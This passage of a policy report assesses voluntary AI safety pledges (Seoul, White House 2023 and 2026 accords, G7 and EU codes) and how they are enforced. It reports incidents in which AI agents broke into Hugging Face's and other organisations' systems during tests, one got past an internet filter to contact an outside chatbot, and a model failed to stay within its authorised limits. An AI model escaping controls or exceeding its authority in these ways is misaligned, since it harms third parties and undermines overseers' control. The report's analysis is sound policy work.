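All four made a similar promise at home in December 2024, when they and thirteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of a state-backed industry alliance, according to Zhang and colleagues. The signatories promised to assess models before releasing them, keep testing them, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. In July 2025 five more companies signed an updated version, which also called for better assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields".

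These promises resemble the parts of the Seoul text about testing and safeguards, but the passages that Zhang and colleagues describe include no threshold for intolerable risk or promise to stop. A survey they cite found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to replicate themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results.

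Chinese developers also work under binding rules. Before offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion, companies must register their models and pass a security assessment. But these rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security, not catastrophic risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have published a framework that Chinese companies could choose to adopt, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

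Signing at Seoul seems to have made little difference to companies that did not follow it with a safety framework. In the Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks, the signatories Z.ai and Mistral received a D- and an F, the same grades as the non-signatories Alibaba and DeepSeek, respectively. The panel gave companies without a framework some credit for signing either set of commitments, so the signatories' grades may be too high. Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but if signing alone changed much, the grades would probably show some difference.

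### The pauses of 2026

The first serious test of the halting clause came in the summer of 2026. In July, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

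OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

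The second stop was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run and announced it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

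Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

One would hope to see this from a company that took the halting clause seriously. OpenAI gave up training time and a planned product, a much bigger sacrifice than publishing a framework. But the Seoul commitments are only one possible reason it did so.

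OpenAI's own framework explains the August pause well. Under a provision quoted by METR, OpenAI should halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI resumed work and released the model once it was satisfied with its safeguards. The decision was up to its leadership, which can override the company's internal safety advisers, so outsiders have to trust the leadership's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

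The framework explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well. In METR's comparison, the risks that OpenAI tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that exceeds its authority might contribute to any of these, but exceeding authority is not a separate category with its own threshold. An agent that ignores its user's limits is also a bad product, so a company might delay its release for commercial reasons even without a safety framework.

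The timing of the stops best fits the incidents. Each stop came after an OpenAI system acted outside its intended limits, within about a month in August and within days in September. This is limited reassurance, because a threshold is meant to prompt a stop before anything goes wrong. In July, the agents attacked a real company before OpenAI knew they were responsible.

Government pressure was also growing. In June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend a newly released model, Fable 5, on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a US senator was investigating the Hugging Face attack by mid-September. OpenAI therefore knew that the government could order it to stop a release, which gave it a reason to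 stop voluntarily, much like the Japanese steelmakers who limited their exports.

Anthropic's conduct helps to separate these explanations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Its models had also broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Six months earlier, Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause, so a specific promise in a company's framework was evidently not necessary for a temporary stop after an incident. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so some influence from them cannot be ruled out, but the companies had much stronger and more immediate reasons to act.

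The Seoul commitments therefore probably had little direct effect on the pauses. They also can't have contributed much to OpenAI's framework, since its first version had already come out in December 2023. The pauses didn't test the hardest part of the promise, the halting clause, under which a company might have to abandon a valuable model for good, before any incident, while its rivals carried on. Both companies stopped for a limited time or held back one version of a model, and OpenAI's largest training run had already resumed by the end of August.

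## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

Companies made two further sets of AI safety pledges to the US government, in 2023 under President Biden and in September 2026 under President Trump. These pledges are not international, but most of the companies that an international code would have to reach have signed at least one set. The main exceptions are the Chinese developers and France's Mistral. Researchers have had time to check the 2023 pledges company by company. The 2026 pledges came as a US regulator was investigating AI companies for possibly misleading the public.

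### Eight promises

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all sixteen companies. The table gives their average score for each commitment.

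| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking | 35% |
| Information sharing | To exchange information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Model weights | To store weights securely, limit access to them and watch for disloyal insiders | 17% or 23% |
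| Outside reports | To reward people who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Provenance | To mark AI-generated sound and pictures so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish models' abilities, limitations and safety tests | 64% |
| Societal risks | To support research and staff working on safety, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| Great challenges | To help with problems such as cancer and climate change, and to educate the public | 35% |

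The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it would not have applied to a company that never overtook its rivals. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out soon after the announcement that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect a release. A company could find that its model helped people make weapons and still release it without breaking its commitments. The Seoul commitments later added thresholds to fill this gap. The companies also promised to release weights "only when intended", which left Meta free to keep publishing its models' weights.

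### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the pledge. They looked for evidence that the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and news reports. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 resulting decisions, recording a source and a quotation. They disagreed on 117, which the whole team then discussed. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the team attributes much of it to the pledge's vague wording.

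One indicator, for example, was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. To get the point, a company had to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. They had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and allowed their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers overall, failed.

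The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored 13 percent, with four. The worst result was on protecting model weights, though the exact figure is uncertain. In the abstract Wang and colleagues give an average of 17 percent, but in the results they give 22.9 percent. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the charts. Three companies scored two thirds, two scored one third and ten scored nothing, so

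without Palantir's points: (3 × 66.7 + 2 × 33.3) / 16 = 17%

with them: (3 × 66.7 + 2 × 33.3 + 100) / 16 = 23%.

The overall average is about 53 percent either way, but it overstates the companies' performance. Half of them did not make models that produce sound or pictures, and they received all four points for marking such content because they had nothing to mark. Every company also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and another for describing what its models could do, which any company selling a product does anyway. A company whose models produced neither sound nor pictures could therefore collect 6 of the 30 points, or 20 percent, without changing much.

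In other ways the scores may be too harsh. A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which does not prove a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. A company may watch its staff closely for spies and have good reason not to describe how. Salesforce said it rewarded people who reported security flaws. The scheme may have covered its AI systems, but Salesforce did not specify this, so it got no point.

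The researchers gave a company credit for helpful steps even when it was doing something contrary elsewhere, so a point does not prove good conduct either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

### Why the first signatories did better

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September scored an average of 45 percent. Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group's two extra months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before they were scored. They think the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better, which would make the gap largely a selection effect.

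Six of the seven early signatories had joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, by 2024, and these six got the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the average for the September group. One company is limited evidence, but signing early evidently did not guarantee a good result. The White House had also written the commitments with frontier AI developers in mind. A promise to guard model weights, for example, makes little sense for a company that mostly builds on other companies' models.

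The study cannot show how much of the conduct the pledge caused. Nobody scored the same companies before July 2023, and the researchers did not score any company that had refused to sign. Their automated search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signature.

Ee and O'Brien report that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announcement. The signatories had promised to set up or join such a body, but four large companies can hardly have organised one in five days. They had presumably planned it while negotiating the pledge, and may have promised something they already meant to do.

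OpenAI and Anthropic later gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, which is a stronger case. They were the only companies to get the point for sharing information with government. The pledge may have encouraged them to give this access, but it also required a government institute with staff who could use it.

The researchers recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and allow the public to check them, for instance through a report after six months on what each signatory has done.

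### The road to a new pledge

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the companies' commitments. In June 2026 he ordered a new voluntary scheme, under which the government would examine frontier models before their public release. Officials finished the rules by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that leading companies had still not seen the details when the White House invited them to a briefing on 4 August, and that a company not invited might have to decide whether to take part without reading the rules. The White House then declined to publish them, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), so outsiders cannot judge whether a company meets them.

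Pressure for something more visible grew over the summer, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He feared that AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet" in six months to a year, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

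Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", which expresses agreement but does not commit xAI to admitting evaluators.

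The main argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is timing. An outside tester usually receives a nearly finished model for a limited period. By then the developer's staff may have been using it for some time, as OpenAI has acknowledged of its own models. An evaluator inside the company could see a dangerous result during training and whether the staff acted on it. But such an evaluator depends on the company for access, and may get too friendly with colleagues or fear losing the job. The value of the arrangement also depends largely on whom the evaluator may tell, because the public still has to trust the company if only the company hears about a problem.

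Coordinating the pace of AI development also carries antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Australian baby formula makers faced the same problem and needed their regulator's permission to restrict marketing together. Companies can avoid most of this risk by making promises that each can keep alone, such as admitting evaluators.

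Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. Seventeen days after Amodei's proposal, he signed a much milder document with him and five other executives.

### Four layers of control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 takes its name from the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, are not on the list.

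The Accord's single page of text describes four layers of control. The first is the controls themselves. For example, a company training an agent that can use a web browser might run software that watches the agent's connections and stops it from logging in to a stranger's computer. The company should have similar controls for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, both in training and after release. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone repairs any faults. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating properly. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

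The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Business Standard points out that the Accord does not provide for a common auditor or specify a testing method. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding".

The Accord's most serious weakness is probably that it sets no standard for the controls. The auditor assesses whether they operate as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. If the software in the example checks the agent's connections only once a day, the auditor can truthfully report that it is working, even though the agent could break into a hospital's network between checks. Muskie's commission had the same limitation, because it compared Nestlé's conduct with what Nestlé had signed. Financial auditors, by contrast, apply accounting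 standards that their clients did not write.

Mondaq nevertheless considers the external audit the most interesting part of the Accord, and sees some advantage in leaving the details open, because developers know their technology better than regulators do and a detailed list of safeguards could soon be obsolete. This is a good reason not to fix every test in advance, but a weaker one for having no minimum, since a rule such as "the auditor may test any model before release" would not become obsolete when the models changed.

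The Accord also adds little new. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies were already taking some of its steps in some form or had promised to. The auditor's reports go to directors, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them or to hold back a model that fails. The directors may not be independent if the company's founder controls the votes that elect the board. The 2023 commitments included public reporting, so outsiders may find the Accord harder to check.

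### Dates, but apparently no auditors yet

The signed text contained no deadlines, but officials set some when they met the six signatories on 3 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will put its controls in place. Companies should have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The White House used weaker language for a board committee than for the auditor, saying companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord.

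No company appears to have named its auditor by 4 December. Since a missed deadline would be easy to see, most will probably hire one in time, much as several companies published safety frameworks just before the Paris summit. But a company can meet the deadline by hiring a firm that examines very little. To judge an audit, the public would need to know which models the auditor may test, what it found and what the company did about it.

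The officials at the December meeting belonged to the administration's AI task force, evidently the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump had announced on 4 October. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and much of competition law. The force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. It is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027. It can ask the companies about their progress, as it did in December, but the Accord gives it no power to punish them.

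### Proposals for a law

The Accord's signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Members of Congress had already proposed a similar law. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026, would require independent audits, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

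In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. This would settle whom an evaluator may tell, a decision that voluntary arrangements can leave to the company.

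Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that there was a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused harm on this scale. A judge could act before any harm occurred, but the government would need good evidence of a danger greater than any yet seen. The draft would also override some state laws. AFP reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

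A company that lobbies for a law may want to reduce the risk from its rivals, to replace stricter state rules, or both. Anthropic's draft fits either motive. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate without a strong federal law, so its willingness to let federal law override state laws depends on its own draft being strong enough.

The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But these majorities fall short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump has resisted new safety rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore describes the scope and timing of any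 law as uncertain, although several proposals have support from both parties. States have acted sooner than Congress. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors, which could supply part of the standard missing from the Accord.

### Can a broken pledge be deception?

Some of these promises may be legally enforceable without a new law from Congress, because the FTC Act already forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC generally has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions. This applies even if the company made the claim voluntarily. For example, the FTC and seven states are suing the telehealth company Hims and Hers, which allegedly shared customers' health information with Meta and others despite assurances about privacy, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates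 (November 9* (2026).

The same reasoning could apply to a safety pledge. Suppose a developer tells customers on its website that an independent auditor checks its models, and a hospital buys its chatbot partly for that reason. If the developer never hired an auditor, the claim is specific, false and important to the buyer. The FTC could also demand internal documents instead of guessing from missing evidence, as Wang and colleagues did.

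Most of the pledges are harder to enforce as consumer deception. It is hard to prove that a company failed to "advance privacy". A broken promise is not necessarily deceptive, because the company may have meant it at the time. A promise to the White House may not count as a claim to consumers unless the company repeats it in its marketing. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care how the developer stores its weights, although a theft of those weights could endanger millions of people. And the victims of a rogue agent may never have been the developer's customers or, like Hugging Face when it was broken into, may not have been harmed by relying on its advertising.

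The FTC's remedies are limited too. For a first breach of the general ban on deception, it can usually get an order to stop but not a fine. It can seek fines of up to $53,088 per violation under some specific rules, such as the one against impersonating businesses or government agencies, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (October 26)* (2026). In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's most direct way of getting refunds for consumers. An order can still be useful because it makes part of a voluntary pledge binding on the company, which risks fines if it later breaks the order.

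But a company can also obey such an order by withdrawing the claim and leaving the model as it is, because deception law requires companies to tell the truth about their safety measures but doesn't require them to adopt any. Vigorous enforcement might even discourage promises, since a cautious lawyer would advise a company to say that it "aims" to hire an auditor, or to say nothing. Companies that want hospitals and banks as customers would still have some reason to make firm claims, and those claims would be more credible if false ones had consequences.

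It is unclear whether the FTC will bring such a case. Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework* reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the agency to issue a policy statement on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. However, the order was mainly meant to clear away burdensome state laws, not to enforce safety promises. Ferguson, who heads the FTC, also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he is working to keep American AI companies ahead.

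CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on 30 September that the agency had begun an inquiry. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to gather information about possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A case about broken assurances would probably start with the marketing materials. The FTC has not said publicly that it regards the White House pledges as enforceable, and its demands are not accusations of wrongdoing.

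Eight state attorneys general went further and, also on 14 October, each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the attorneys general allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. These cases concern harm to users rather than catastrophic risk, but a judge may have to decide how specific a safety claim must be before a company can be liable for it.

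## The G7 and EU codes for AI developers: one without enforcement, one with it

American officials have yet to establish whether consumer law covers a broken AI safety pledge. The European Union took a more direct route by backing its voluntary code for AI developers with a law. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a code that covers similar topics but has no law behind it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all reported under the G7 code and signed the EU one, so the two codes allow a rough comparison of how the same companies act with and without legal backing.

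### The G7 code and its questionnaire

In 2023, when Japan chaired the group, the G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed on a code of conduct. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, offers "voluntary guidance" that developers are meant to follow "in line with a risk-based approach", taking more care where the danger is greater.

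CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* summarises the code's eleven actions. Developers should identify risks, look for weaknesses after release, report publicly on their systems, share information and have policies for managing risk. They should keep their systems secure, mark AI-generated content, and put safeguards on the data they feed into their models. The other actions concern safety research, global problems and technical standards. Most of this is close to what seven American companies had promised the White House a few months earlier.

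At first nobody collected information on whether developers followed the code. According to Brookings, an American think tank, the G7 agreed in March 2024 to work with the OECD on a way to monitor compliance. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened it to everyone at the Paris summit in February 2025.

The questionnaire has seven sections, on topics such as how a company identifies risks and how it supports digital literacy. Companies have to answer every question in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under each company's name. This avoids the anonymity that weakens FAO's fisheries questionnaire.

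The checks are minimal, however. OECD staff verify that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work, but not that its answers are true. Suppose a developer says that before releasing any model, it tests whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and links to a description of the tests. If it had skipped them for its latest model, the OECD's checks would not reveal this. The OECD may request further, non-public information, but it cannot compel a company to provide it.

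A company that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire gets its name and logo on an OECD web page. This small reward does not depend on how careful the developer is. The OECD warns that reporting does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

### Who reported, and what the OECD concluded

The first reports were due by 15 April 2025 (Inside Global Tech, 2025), and the OECD asks companies to update them every year. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, Fujitsu and NTT were among those that had reported by September (Zawya, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, 2025). Amazon also reported in 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). UDLAP, a Mexican university, put the total at 24 organisations by late 2025.

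That total is weak evidence about frontier AI developers, because any organisation that builds, supplies or uses advanced AI may report, and the participants include advisory firms and educational institutions. Reports also vary in length, with 23 pages from Amazon and 10 from ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, though a shorter report could be more honest.

Meta and xAI appear not to have reported under the G7 code in 2025. Chinese developers probably could not have, since eligibility is limited to OECD members and related countries. The G7 code, like the Hague Code on missiles, therefore lacks some important parties, though in this case the organisers' own rules seem to keep some of them out.

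In its analysis of the first round, the OECD concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate them. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD blog post, presented preliminary findings from the same reports. Both rely on what the companies wrote about themselves, and the companies chose to take part. A single round can show a trend only if the companies describe their own past accurately. The OECD may well be right, but the questionnaire would have supported its conclusion equally well if several companies had exaggerated.

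The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 2 June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis. Comparing a company's earlier and new reports could be more useful than reading either alone, because it makes dropped promises easy to spot. Outsiders compared versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks in the same way and noticed that both companies had weakened them.

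### A voluntary code for meeting a legal duty

The EU's AI Act has bound the providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

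The Act words these duties broadly and does not specify, for example, what counts as an adequate evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the few providers of the most advanced models need the safety and security chapter.

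Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the law beneath it binds developers whether or not they sign. A signatory can show that it evaluated a model properly by following the code's steps, while a developer that refuses to sign must convince the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, that its own method is good enough. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That is an exaggeration, since Meta refused, but companies did have a stronger incentive to sign than a logo on a web page.

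Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some small companies, such as Accexible, had been on the European Commission's list in April but were no longer there. The leading developers fall into three groups:

| Position on the EU code | Leading developers | Consequence |
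|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | May use the code to show compliance |
| Signed only safety and security | xAI | Must show compliance on transparency and copyright in another way |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Must show compliance in another way for any model they offer in the EU |

Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. The code does go beyond the Act on outside evaluators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Act lets developers evaluate their own models. The code requires an outside evaluator unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. Yet Henna Virkkunen,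 the Commission's vice-president for technology, has described using outside experts as an obligation under the Act. If the Commission holds Meta to that, it will be treating part of a voluntary code as a legal requirement.

### From questions to a possible investigation

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year and instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The AI Office may also run its own evaluations (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). An implementing regulation of July 2026, summarised by the law firm Sorainen, sets out how the Commission may get access to a model for these evaluations.

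The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks.

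By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself.

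In October Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen mentioned the same subjects as the August requests, so she may have been describing those letters. On 6 November the Commission asked more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models were getting harder to monitor.

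The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but has not fined anyone under these rules.

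A fine would probably lead to a dispute over whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree with the Commission's view. On the official's reading, a developer could run a reckless test without breaking the law, provided nothing escaped. A stricter reading relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing their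 most advanced models, as well as from selling them.

The timing could also cause trouble, because the attack on Hugging Face took place in mid-July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The AI Office may also be too small for its job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the non-profit Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. Even so, the AI Office can demand documents, which puts it in a much better position than a National Contact Point with two officials and no such power.

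### The same companies under both codes

Risk assessment and incident reporting appear in both texts, and developers have disclosed something about each.

| | G7 code | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment: what the text asks | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release | Assess and reduce systemic risks; the code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Risk assessment: what companies disclose | A public account of their methods, in their own words | Information for the AI Office, which can ask for more |
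| Incidents: what the text asks | Work towards sharing information and reporting incidents, with no deadline | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Incidents: what companies disclose | A general description of how they handle incidents | Reports on particular incidents, though not a complete picture |

Suppose a developer's AI agents break into a hospital's computers. Under the G7 code, the developer should be willing to share information about the break-in, and might mention its procedures for such cases in its next yearly report. Under the EU code, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, two days if the agents seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and ten days if someone died as a result.

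In practice, the EU's advantage is smaller than the wording suggests. Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A reporting duty can solve that problem only if it also makes companies watch their agents more closely. OpenAI also admitted to the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to report serious incidents to outsiders, which is hard to reconcile with the EU code it had signed in 2025.

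The public can read more about companies' risk assessments under the G7 code, though it is the weaker of the two. The OECD publishes every answer companies give, while much of what they tell the EU's AI Office is not published. But the AI Office can tell a company that its answer is inadequate and ask again, as it did in November, with the threat of a fine.

### What legal backing seems to add

Five companies gave the OECD general descriptions under the G7 code. Under the EU code, at least two of the five gave the AI Office reports on particular failures and then answered further questions. Comparing the same companies rules out one kind of selection effect, in which one code attracts more careful companies than the other. The obvious explanation for the difference is that the EU code has legal backing.

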